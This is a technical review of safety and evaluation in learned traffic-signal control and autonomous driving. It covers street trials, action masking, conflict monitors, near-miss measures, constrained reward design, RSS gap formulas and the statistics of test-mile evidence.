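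The study's design also limits the findings. The ten runs varied car arrivals, but Kwesiga and colleagues report only one trained agent of each kind, so the test can't show how often training fails. They chose demand between 50% and 105% of capacity because minimum green times determine most of the timing in light traffic, as maximum green times do when an intersection is overloaded. The savings therefore apply to the hours when adaptive control can help most. The agent also had a count of the vehicles in each lane, which ordinary detectors do not provide, and it was not compared with a max-pressure controller that had the same counts.

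### Changing more than the demand

Conditions other than demand can also differ on the street. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, argue that testing an agent under the same conditions it was trained in shows little about how it would perform in real use. Their benchmark has ten road networks from five places, including RESCO's two cities. An agent trains in one simulator and then controls signals in a second that differs in one respect: its sensors, how it carries out phase changes, how its traffic moves or the goal the agent is scored on.

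Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse, and delayed phase changes hurt performance the most. Some real signals delay the change to show a countdown. If the agent decides every 10 seconds and the countdown lasts 20, the new phase starts two decisions later, when the queues may be quite different. Among sensor problems, a shorter detection range typically hurt performance more than failed detectors.

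Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 remedies. Delays were fairly easy to correct, because an agent can predict the queues for when the new phase starts. For the other kinds of change, a remedy that helped on one network could worsen results on another. Methods that estimate what has changed generally did better than domain randomisation, which trains an agent with randomised settings, so an engineer who uses randomisation still needs to test whether it helped. However, the comparison of individual networks relies on one run per setting, and the scores for sensors, phase changes and traffic come from each method's five best versions. The "real" conditions were also simulated.

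### San Anselmo and Haidian

Results from real streets avoid the simulator's errors, but the systems behind the best-known figures do not necessarily use reinforcement learning. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that began running in August 2025 at "The Hub", the busiest intersection in Marin County. The controller tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates upcoming traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of its permitted signal plans. This is closer to predictive control than to a trained policy, and the department does not mention reinforcement learning.

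Time spent at the intersection fell by about 30%, which saved drivers a combined 91 hours at a cost to the city of 30 cents an hour. If 91 hours is 30% of the earlier total, that total was about 300 hours, but the department doesn't say what period it covers. The department also doesn't say which dates it compared or how good the old timings were, and it gives no results from a similar intersection that kept its old controller.

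Beijing Daily's news report *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a larger installation at 19 intersections in Beijing's Haidian district. The system produces about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of the intersections, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. A 21% rise in speed reduces travel time over the same distance by about 17%.

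The report gives no results for the other six intersections, doesn't explain the index or how the periods before and after were compared, and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. It contrasts the new system with traditional signals that repeat one plan all day. If the 13 intersections did run that way, four ordinary plans for different times of day might have achieved part of the improvement. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

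### Traffic-R1 in simulation and on the street

Traffic-R1 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a written description of the queues, writes out its reasoning and names a phase. Zou and colleagues first trained it on 3,000 traffic situations, rewarding it for choosing the phase that human experts had approved. The model gave several answers to each situation, and training favoured answers that scored above the group's average. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. They then trained the model on a simulated grid of 16 intersections, rewarding it for short queues and waits.

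In the simulated tests, Traffic-R1 controlled road networks it had not trained on. It had the shortest travel times in all five sets of traffic when the other learners had also trained only on the artificial grid, partly because they performed so badly on new networks. CoLight averaged 472 seconds on one set of Jinan traffic, longer than fixed-time control, but 272 when it had trained on that traffic. When the baselines trained on the test traffic, Advanced-CoLight had shorter travel times than Traffic-R1 in three of the five sets, with 247 seconds against 270 in the widest case. For travel time, this contradicts Zou and colleagues' claim that Traffic-R1 beats all the baselines even under those conditions.

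Traffic-R1 was also tested at ten connected intersections in a large Chinese city, which serve more than 55,000 vehicles a day. For six weeks, control alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and human operators. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue was 31.3 under Traffic-R1 and 34.5 under the operators, a reduction of 9.3%. The longest queue fell by 4.4%, and staff's daily work fell from over two hours to over half an hour.

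Alternating weeks is a much better design than a single before-and-after comparison, because a slow change in traffic affects both controllers. But safety rules kept the trial from testing an agent that chooses phases from live queues. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from 30 days of records, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and traffic engineers review and approve it. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under supervision. The trial therefore compared manual control with the combination of a forecast, a language model and human review. An ordinary timing program, which nobody tested, might have done as well with the same forecast.

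Six weeks also provide limited evidence. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six, so even if Traffic-R1's three weeks had all been better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Zou and colleagues don't publish weekly figures, so readers can't check whether the difference was that consistent. In the abstract of their July 2026 version, they report a reduction in queues of more than 5%.

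They also note that reinforcement learning is still rarely used to control signals on real streets. Theirs is the only street trial described here of a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it does not show how well a policy would do if it controlled signals continuously from live data.

### Predictive control in Chattanooga

Wang and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) did use live data in a trial in Chattanooga, but their controller was predictive and did not learn. From 8 to 11 June 2021, it adjusted the splits at four intersections on Shallowford Road between 11:30 and 13:30. It used traffic data averaged over five minutes and left four minutes between updates. The table shows how delay between 12:00 and 13:00 changed compared with the weeks before and after. The last column uses more detailed data from individual vehicles, but the team does not specify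 the hours or the comparison period for those data.

| Day | Week before | Week after | Detailed vehicle data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −30% | −20% | −57% |
| Wednesday | −30% | −32% | −61% |
| Thursday | −23% | −23% | −47% |
| Friday | −8% | −17% | −14% |

The choice of comparison week changes Friday's result by a factor of two, although the four-day average is about 23% with either week. The choice of data has a larger effect on the average, which is 45% with the detailed data. The team compared only neighbouring weeks because demand patterns were still changing after the pandemic shutdowns. All eight hours of the trial took place in one week, so anything unusual about that week would affect every row.

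The trial probably shows a real improvement, because delay fell on all four days compared with both weeks. But the city may not have needed real-time control to get it. Under the old plan, the westbound left turn on the bridge had too little green time, and its queue blocked the road behind, while westbound through traffic had more green time than it needed. An engineer could have moved some of that extra time to the left turn with a single permanent change to the plan.

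### What a before-and-after figure leaves out

An engineer can easily account for a poorly tuned old plan by retiming the signal and measuring delay again before installing the new controller. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the controller would include the benefit of retiming.

Small seasonal changes in traffic can have a large effect on waiting times. In a simple queue with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to x/(1 − x), where x is demand as a share of capacity. If school holidays reduce demand by 5%, from 95% of capacity to about 90%, the wait falls by half. The effect at a signal is smaller because some of the wait comes from the red light itself, but an improvement measured in a trial that starts in June could easily come from the holidays rather than the new controller.

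Comparison intersections that keep their old controllers can help separate the new controller's effect from other changes in delay. If delay falls from 40 to 30 seconds at the trial site, a before-and-after comparison gives a 25% improvement. If delay also falls from 40 to 35 seconds at similar intersections nearby, the new controller accounts for 5 seconds of the reduction, or 14% of the 35 seconds expected without it. The comparison intersections must be far enough away that the trial doesn't change their traffic.

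Drivers who leave can also make an intersection look better. Suppose 900 cars on the main road wait 30 seconds each and 100 on the side road wait 60, for an average of 33. If 60 of the side-road drivers take a detour that delays them 90 seconds instead, the average at the intersection falls to 31.3 seconds, even though nobody's trip is faster and 60 drivers' trips are slower. The engineer therefore has to measure traffic and travel times on the surrounding streets too. Conversely, a good controller's shorter delays can attract drivers from other roads, and the added traffic hides part of the benefit.

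Switching between the old and new controllers on randomly chosen days keeps seasonal changes in traffic from systematically favoring either one, and it gives more comparisons than switching every week. If average delay has a day-to-day standard deviation of 20% and the days are independent, a 10% improvement reaches two standard errors only after about 32 days with each controller, or 13 weeks of weekdays. Drivers may change their routes too slowly for daily switching to show the full difference, so a trial of diversion needs longer blocks.

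A six-week trial is too short to show whether crashes have increased. An intersection that averages six crashes a year has a 50% chance of having none in six weeks. If the new controller raised the crash rate by half, that chance would still be 35%, so six weeks without a crash would be little evidence that the rate hadn't risen. Hard braking and near misses are more frequent and give an earlier warning, but engineers need to rule out dangerous signal changes before any of these events occur.

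## Keeping a learned signal controller safe

The surest way to prevent dangerous signal changes is to make the agent unable to cause them. A learned controller can reasonably choose the next permitted phase and, within limits, how long its green lasts. It should never control whether conflicting movements have green together, how short the yellow and red clearance may be, or how much time pedestrians get to cross. Conventional signal equipment already handles these functions, and an engineer can leave it in place beneath the agent.

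### The equipment below the agent

In this arrangement the agent requests a phase from the signal controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet, rather than switching the lamps itself. Before it starts the next green, the controller applies the minimum green, the yellow, the red clearance and the pedestrian clearance (the time people need to finish crossing).

Müller and colleagues built a simulated version of this arrangement, called LemgoRL, for a congested intersection in the German town of Lemgo. Traffic engineers wrote the rules in commercial signal-design software. Once a second, the agent requests a phase, and the rules determine whether the signal changes to it. If pedestrians still need the current phase, the request has no effect. A change from east–west to north–south traffic must pass through an all-red phase. These rules could also run in the controller at the real intersection,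 so an agent trained with them would face the same constraints there.

The conflict monitor is a device separate from the controller and wired to the lamp circuits. It compares the lamps that are actually lit with a list of movements that may have green or yellow together. If a forbidden combination lasts about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and sets the signals flashing. Modern monitors also react to a missing red or a yellow that is too short. Because the monitor checks the lamps themselves, it works equally well whether the fault lies in a learned policy, the controller's software or the wiring. But flashing signals handle heavy traffic badly and usually keep flashing until a technician arrives, so the monitor is a last resort.

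### Dangers that pass every check

These layers reliably prevent conflicting greens, but a signal can obey all of them and still cause crashes. *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023) explains that each of Lemgo's eight phases contains only movements that conflict partly or not at all. Partial conflicts include left turns through gaps in oncoming traffic, which most conflict monitors have to allow. In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2022) adopt a stricter rule from US guidance, which treats such a turn as unsafe if more than 15% of oncoming drivers exceed 45 mph.

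Frequent switching causes rear-end crashes. When the light turns yellow, some drivers are at a distance where they could either stop or continue. If one brakes while the driver behind expects to follow through, they may collide. Even when the yellow is long enough for each driver, the two may still choose differently. With five seconds lost per change, a signal with 15-second greens turns yellow 180 times an hour, compared with 80 times for one with 40-second greens.

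Long waits are dangerous too, because they tempt pedestrians to cross on red. The pedestrian clearance protects only those who started on the walk signal. A side road that rarely gets a green is also a safety problem, because frustrated drivers take risks. For this reason, the agent in Fang and Sadeh's *Alleviating Traffic Congestion* loses reward for long reds.

A legal green can also send cars into a road without enough room for them. A lane 150 metres long holds about 20 cars. If 12 are already waiting there and a 33-second green releases 17 more, nine won't fit and may block the upstream intersection. An engineer can guard against some of these dangers with fixed rules, such as capping the length of a red or closing a phase whose exit is full. Fixed rules are less suited to limiting how often a signal turns yellow, because the right frequency is a matter of degree.

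### Action masking

LemgoRL's rules reject a forbidden request after the agent has made it, while action masking removes the forbidden phases before the agent chooses. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) compares the two methods at the Lemgo intersection. It represents the phases as a graph, with an arrow for each permitted change. Which arrows are open depends on which phases have already run and for how long. For instance, a phase that serves pedestrians must last at least 10 seconds before they lose their green.

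Every second the program works out which phases the signal can reach and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It does this by giving each forbidden phase a very large negative score before converting scores into probabilities. If the policy gives three phases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

Kwesiga and colleagues use the same technique in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. US controllers run two sequences of phases in parallel, and both must finish with the main road before either may start on the side road, a restriction called the barrier. In tests by Al Rafi and colleagues, barrier rules blocked about 43% of phase changes, so a controller on the street would often refuse requests from an agent trained without those rules. Every remedy they tried worked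 better when the agent's highest-ranked permitted phase replaced the refused one.

Müller and Sabatelli trained five agents of each design. The table gives the averages over all five, where a wait is the longest at each lane or crossing:

| Design | Queue (m) | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests checked afterwards | 63.2 | 66.2 | 13.9 |
| Mask with safety rules | 51.7 | 54.2 | 18.1 |
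| Mask with safety and driver-stress rules | 54.0 | 59.6 | 14.2 |

Masking made training more reliable. Two of the five agents without a mask got stuck with a poor policy, while all ten masked agents learned a good one, probably because they had fewer useless actions to explore. Müller and Sabatelli average only the best three agents of each design, which leaves out the two failures. But pedestrians waited about four seconds longer with the safety mask alone, which can guarantee them enough time to cross but not a short wait. The reward gave their waits a quarter of the weight of vehicle waits, and the masked agents were better at exploiting that.

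Müller and Sabatelli conclude that a masked agent needs no separate safety layer. Omitting one seems unwise on a street, because an independent check costs very little and, without it, a programming error in the mask would send a forbidden request straight to the lamps.

A mask also enforces only the rules someone has written down. Du and colleagues filtered their agent's actions to give unsafe left turns a red light. Collisions fell by 94% at an artificial intersection and by 86% at one modelled on Cologne. Some of the remaining collisions involved a left-turning car and an oncoming car that had entered on yellow. In others, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the intersection when its light turned red. The rules covered left turns but not the timing of the yellow, so the filter did not intervene.

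### Near misses as a measure of danger

Engineers need a way to measure the dangers that no fixed rule removes. Crashes on the street are too rare to use for this, and simulated drivers in SUMO normally don't crash because their driving rules keep them at a safe distance. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures to count near misses, or conflicts. This approach assumes that conflicts and crashes arise in related ways, according to *HERMES* (2026).

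Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present path and speed. For a car following another, it is

TTC = gap / (speed of the follower − speed of the leader)

A car travelling at 14 metres per second, 15 metres behind one travelling at 4, has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. Al Rafi and colleagues count anything below that as a conflict. The measure misses some obvious dangers, such as two cars travelling five metres apart at 14 metres per second, which have no time-to-collision because the gap isn't closing. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there, suits crossing paths better. If a left-turning car clears the oncoming lane one second before the next car arrives, the post-encroachment time is one second.

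FHWA offers a free program, SSAM, that computes such measures from simulated traffic, and has examined how SSAM's results differ between vendors' simulators. Conflict counts depend on how the simulated drivers behave, and simulated drivers who are never distracted will have fewer conflicts than real ones. The counts are more useful for comparing two controllers in the same simulator than for predicting crashes.

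Less delay doesn't always mean fewer conflicts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *More efficient adaptive signal timing settings* (2020) summarises simulations in which an adaptive system called Kadence did not always produce fewer conflicts than timings optimised in advance. A learned controller therefore has to be trained, or at least tested, on a measure of safety. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) describes a Q-learning signal whose reward is based on predicted crash risk, estimated from the most severe conflicts. Its developers checked it against traffic video from British Columbia. Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024) trained a deep Q-network and examined rear-end and crossing conflicts. It makes sense to distinguish the two, since a change in timing can reduce one kind and increase the other.

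### A penalty in the reward

The simplest way to train on conflicts is to subtract a penalty for each one. Du and colleagues tested several versions of this idea. To get enough collisions to count, they made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the intersection. The numbers can therefore rank the controllers but say nothing about real crash rates. These are averages over ten runs:

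| Controller | Average delay | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without safety rules | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Penalty in the network's training error | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Filter on actions | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Penalty in the reward, based on safety rules | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum of delay and safety rewards | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Fixed-time plan | 27.4 | 7.0 |

The agent that minimised delay alone had more than three times as many collisions as the fixed-time plan. The filter nearly eliminated collisions but increased delay by 55%, which still left delay 39% lower than under the fixed-time plan. Some of the difference may come from the learning method, because the agent without safety rules was a DQN variant and the safer versions used PPO.

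The agent with the rule-based penalty had no collisions in ten runs, but that is too few runs to show that it is safer than the filter. If its true average were 0.3 collisions per run, ten runs would still contain none about 5% of the time. The filter blocks every action its rules forbid, whereas a penalty only discourages them.

The weight on conflicts determines how strongly the agent avoids them, but no weight corresponds to a fixed level of safety. Suppose policy A causes an average delay of 20 seconds and six conflicts an hour, while policy B causes 25 seconds and one conflict. With a penalty of 1.5 per conflict, A's total penalty is 20 + 9 = 29 and B's is 25 + 1.5 = 26.5, so the agent learns B. If heavier traffic raises the delays to 24 and 35 seconds but leaves the conflict rates unchanged, the totals become 33 and 36.5, and the agent learns A, the more dangerous policy. Du and colleagues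 saw this sensitivity in their tests. The weighted sum worked well when the signal followed a fixed cycle, but failed to keep collisions low when the agent could choose phases in any order.

### A limit instead of a weight

A constrained Markov decision process states the limit directly. The agent has to maximise its return J(π) while keeping an expected cost C(π), such as conflicts per hour, at or below a limit d. The usual method turns this into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

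L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × [C(π) − d]

The policy π is trained to make L as large as possible, while the multiplier λ changes to enforce the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × [C(π) − d])

where η is a small step size. If the limit is three conflicts an hour, the agent causes six, λ is 1 and η is 0.1, then λ rises to 1.3 and conflicts become more expensive. If conflicts fall below three, λ falls too. The engineer chooses a number that a city can discuss, and training finds the weight.

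This is better than guessing the weight, but it limits only the average number of conflicts. In the lighter traffic of the example, the agent prefers A whenever λ is below 1 and B whenever it is above, so training may swing between the two. The agent can meet a limit of three conflicts per hour by using A 40% of the time, even though each of those hours still has six conflicts. The limit also holds only for the traffic used in training. Once the engineer freezes the policy, λ no longer adjusts, and heavier demand can push conflicts over the limit, just as it can with a fixed penalty.

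Fang and Sadeh thought constrained methods could provide more rigorous guarantees, but found that nobody had yet applied them to traffic signals. A limit on averages is unsuitable for conflicting greens, because even one an hour would be intolerable. The mask and the monitor should handle those. A constraint suits events such as hard braking or time-to-collision conflicts, which no signal can eliminate.

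### Phases that change too soon

Müller and Sabatelli's agents sometimes stopped a road and then released it again. When east–west traffic had cleared, the agent switched to all-red, where the signal had to stay for more than six seconds before north–south could start. If new cars arrived from the east or west in that time, it sometimes gave them the green back. Every step was legal, and the behaviour may well have earned the most reward, but drivers on the other road lost their turn. Müller and Sabatelli argue that this causes stress and that stressed drivers are less safe, so they added rules to the mask to forbid it. With these rules, vehicles waited about five seconds longer than with the safety mask alone, though pedestrians waited less.

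In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection*, Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues (2026) penalize premature phase changes, which they call flickers. They worry that small random variations in traffic trigger these changes. Their reward subtracts the queue divided by 5,000, with extra weight if the agent chose an unlikely action, and also subtracts the number of flickers divided by 100. One flicker therefore lowers the reward as much as 50 queued vehicles, or fewer when the extra weight applies. A flicker when no vehicles are present carries an extra penalty.

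On a simulated intersection based on data from Aguascalientes, Mexico, their agent averaged 5.0 on the flicker scale, compared with 21.9 for a DQN agent, and its queues were 42% shorter. Shorter queues are plausible, since fewer signal changes waste less green time. The exact figures are doubtful, because the agent's final queue is 2,426 in the paper's text but 3,921 in a chart.

The flicker measure is also flawed. A fixed-time plan, which never reacts to random variation, scored 20.7, so the measure seems to count ordinary phase changes. A rule-based controller scored almost zero and had longer queues than the fixed-time plan, as one would expect of a signal that hardly ever changes. A more accurate measure would count only greens that end while cars are still arriving or that return to the same road within a few seconds. Velasquez Ortiz and colleagues didn't measure conflicts, so it remains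 an assumption that fewer flickers lead to fewer crashes.

### Failed detectors and false reports

A safe policy still needs reliable sensor data. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors in which a quarter reported no data, and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. Fang and Sadeh note that cameras lose accuracy at night and in bad weather.

When a detector fails, an actuated signal usually wastes green time but still serves every road. A learned controller that receives a zero from a failed detector may well treat the road as empty and keep its drivers waiting at a red light. In some of Al Rafi and colleagues' tests with failed detectors, the controller performed worse with even the best remedy than with none.

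Reports from connected vehicles can also be wrong, because positioning is faulty or someone sends false ones. The program defends against both in much the same way, by checking whether the data are plausible before the agent receives them. For example, a 150-metre lane can't hold 40 cars, and the number of cars in a lane should equal the number that entered minus the number that left. A vehicle that reports its position but never crosses a detector deserves less trust than one that does. Surtrac, an adaptive system that doesn't use reinforcement learning, compares counts from detectors upstream and at the stop line to correct queue estimates that would otherwise be too low, according to Fang and Sadeh.

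A detector that reports no cars is harder to judge, because a broken detector and an empty road can give the same reading. On a road that carries 120 cars an hour at random intervals, about one in 22,000 five-minute periods would have no cars by chance. At six cars an hour, 61% of them would. The time without a car that triggers an alarm therefore has to depend on the usual traffic for that hour.

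When a check fails, the controller should stop using the agent and return to a fixed plan that gives every movement and crossing its turn. The plan needs no detectors, so bad readings can't affect it. It should stay in force until the data have been consistent for some time, since a loose connection could otherwise switch control back and forth every few minutes. The engineer also has to trigger this fallback deliberately during the staged introduction, because an untested fallback may fail when it is needed.

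### Is a model-based controller easier to check?

With a model-based controller, engineers can also watch for trouble by comparing its predictions with detector counts. If it predicts that eight cars will remain after a 10-second green and the detectors count eleven, the engineer can see the error within seconds. One such error means little, but counts that repeatedly exceed the predictions suggest a blocked lane, a failing detector or drivers who leave more slowly than the model assumes. The controller can return to its fixed plan when the average error passes a limit. An engineer can also reject any plan whose predicted queue would reach the upstream intersection.

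A model-free agent gives engineers much less to compare with observed traffic. Its value function predicts a single discounted total of future rewards, which may extend over many minutes, and an error in that total doesn't reveal which road or assumption caused it. An engineer can still run a separate traffic model alongside the agent purely as an alarm, because the advantage comes from having predictions to check, whether or not the controller uses them to choose its actions.

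A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates. Suppose eight plans are equally good and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five cars. On average, the plan with the best prediction will look about seven cars better than it is. A model can therefore be accurate on traffic recorded under the old signal and still be badly wrong about the plans the planner picks. The engineer should measure the model's errors on the plans the controller chose. Q-learning has the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer a model-free agent.

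A model that tracks only cars can predict every queue correctly and still miss most of what makes a signal dangerous, such as pedestrians who lose patience and cross on red. The planner needs the same action mask, timing limits and conflict monitor as any other agent, and the engineer still has to count near misses on the street.

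## Keeping a learned driving agent safe

A faulty car is still moving and has to be brought to a stop among other vehicles, whereas a faulty traffic signal can flash until a technician arrives. Engineers also can't list every forbidden action in advance, because the safety of a lane change or a late brake depends on what other drivers do next. They still use fixed rules to constrain a learned driving agent, but each rule rests on assumptions that don't always hold on the street.

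### Overriding the policy

The simplest safeguard is to check the policy's actions before they reach the controls. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), the check tests the possible actions in descending order of their Q-values and carries out the first safe one. Suppose an agent gives accelerating a Q-value of 12, holding its speed 10 and braking 4, but the car ahead is too close. The check rejects accelerating and holding speed, so the car brakes. *Safe Decision Controller for Autonomous Driving Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar monitor, which replaces an unsafe action with one that satisfies a set of written safety properties.

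Both designs assume that at least one available action is safe. If another car cuts in five metres ahead, every action may fail the check, so the engineer has to choose a default, such as full braking. The check also needs accurate data. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the policy and the check both treat the road as clear.

A check on the current gap can react too late to a danger that is still developing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) combines a hand-written minimum-gap rule with a learned model that predicts further ahead. If the model predicts a near miss or a collision, the agent loses reward during training. Like the conflict penalties for signals, this penalty discourages dangerous actions without forbidding them, so the minimum-gap rule is still necessary.

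### How large a gap is safe

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate the minimum gap from a worst case. Their model, called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes less hard. The gap must be at least

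d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres per second and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 metres per second squared during that time, then brakes at b = 4, while the front car brakes at B = 8. The rear car covers 7.25 metres before it brakes and 28.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 12.25 metres, so the minimum gap is 23.1 metres. If both cars travel at 28 metres per second, the minimum gap is 70.4 metres, about three times as much.

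When the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a during its response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not start. The core of the proof that the rear car never hits the front one is that the gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the prescribed braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the same rule.

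The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. In the 14-metre-per-second example, if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car needs about 2.5 metres more than it has and hits the front car at 4.4 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very large B would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. That would require a gap of 35.4 metres in the example and prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

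The rule also assumes that the rear car can brake at rate b, which it may not on ice, and that its sensors measure both speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system misses one object in 10,000 and the errors are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million. Heavy rain can impair both at once, so the true rate may be much higher.

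RSS has further rules for cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. Another driver can still hit a car that follows all of them. In the middle lane of a busy highway, for example, no action can protect a car from all the cars around it. RSS aims only to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash.

### When the car should stop

If a sensor fails or the car meets conditions it wasn't designed for, the last safeguard is a minimal-risk stop, in which the car pulls over or stops in its lane. A car travelling at 28 metres per second takes 14 seconds and 196 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. It therefore needs backup sensing, steering and brakes that work for at least 14 seconds.

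The manoeuvre also relies on a stopped car being less dangerous than a moving one, which is usually true at the kerb but often false in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Even where stopping is safe for one car, it can be a problem when a whole fleet does it.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections with dark signals and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The power cut produced so many requests that some cars had to wait for an answer. If 30 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 20, 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another five minutes. The event shows that engineers should test a fallback, such as remote staff, with many cars using it at once. It is not evidence of a fault in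 reinforcement learning, since Waymo's explanation concerns the requests to staff.

### Why road miles alone prove little

The obvious way to test all these safeguards together is to drive the car and count the deaths. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is about e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than r, this chance has to fall to 5%, so

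m = ln 20 / r

For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, m is about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

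A short driving record is easy to misread. Human drivers average one death per 92 million miles. A fleet with twice that death rate would have a 14% chance of driving 92 million miles without a death.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% of the true rate requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving. RAND calculated that 100 cars would need about 400 years for this. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need 14 years. But those cars would already be in public use before anyone had the evidence. *Driving to Safety*, RAND's original report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

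The human death rate used as a benchmark for self-driving cars changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, driving 224 million miles without a death would be enough evidence that the cars meet the benchmark. A lower rate would require more miles, even if the cars were equally safe.

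The miles also have to be comparable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a company can accumulate easy miles on empty roads, and that even a small change to the driving software could introduce a new fault. They conclude that testing would have to start again after every change. That seems too strict for a minor update, since the old miles still provide some evidence about the new version, although other tests are needed to tell how much.

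### Training traffic to be dangerous

Almost all the miles a company can afford to drive in a simulator are uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations far more often than human drivers do. They built on the adversarial test environment introduced in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021).

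The surrounding vehicles mostly drive like the people in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability that the agent has learned. The program then corrects for how rare the move is in ordinary traffic, a technique called importance sampling. Each crash counts as

W = P / q

where P is the probability of those events in ordinary traffic and q their probability in the test.

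Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one of every 100,000 ordinary drives but in one of every ten test drives. Each crash after a cut-in in the test counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 test drives contain 100 cut-ins and 20 of those lead to crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20/10,000 divided by 1,000, or two per million drives. In ordinary traffic, a million drives would contain about ten cut-ins and two crashes, which is the same rate.

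The reward is zero if the tested car doesn't crash. If it does, the reward is minus the product of two such weights, one for the policy in training and one for the policy that collected the data. A heavily weighted crash makes the estimate unreliable because it alone can change the average a great deal. The agent therefore learns to frequently produce the kinds of crash that are most likely in real traffic.

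Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the agent controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for making the tested car crash, because too few moments affected whether a crash happened. Feng and colleagues removed the steps when no crash was close, 99.3% of the total, and joined up the rest. The same algorithm, PPO, then learned to cause crashes. Gigaflow's designers also discarded uneventful moments, but to train the driver instead of its opponents.

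The table gives the number of simulated tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

On the highway, this replaces 76 million kilometres of simulated driving with about 36,000. The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for another driving system, about a thousand times faster than ordinary traffic did. Feng and colleagues report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across all their experiments. They also used the method with a real car on two test tracks, where the car responded to virtual vehicles as though they were on the road.

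The corrected crash rates matched those in ordinary simulated traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. The overall match is good evidence that the correction works. The match by type is weaker evidence, because the 234 million ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes across all types.

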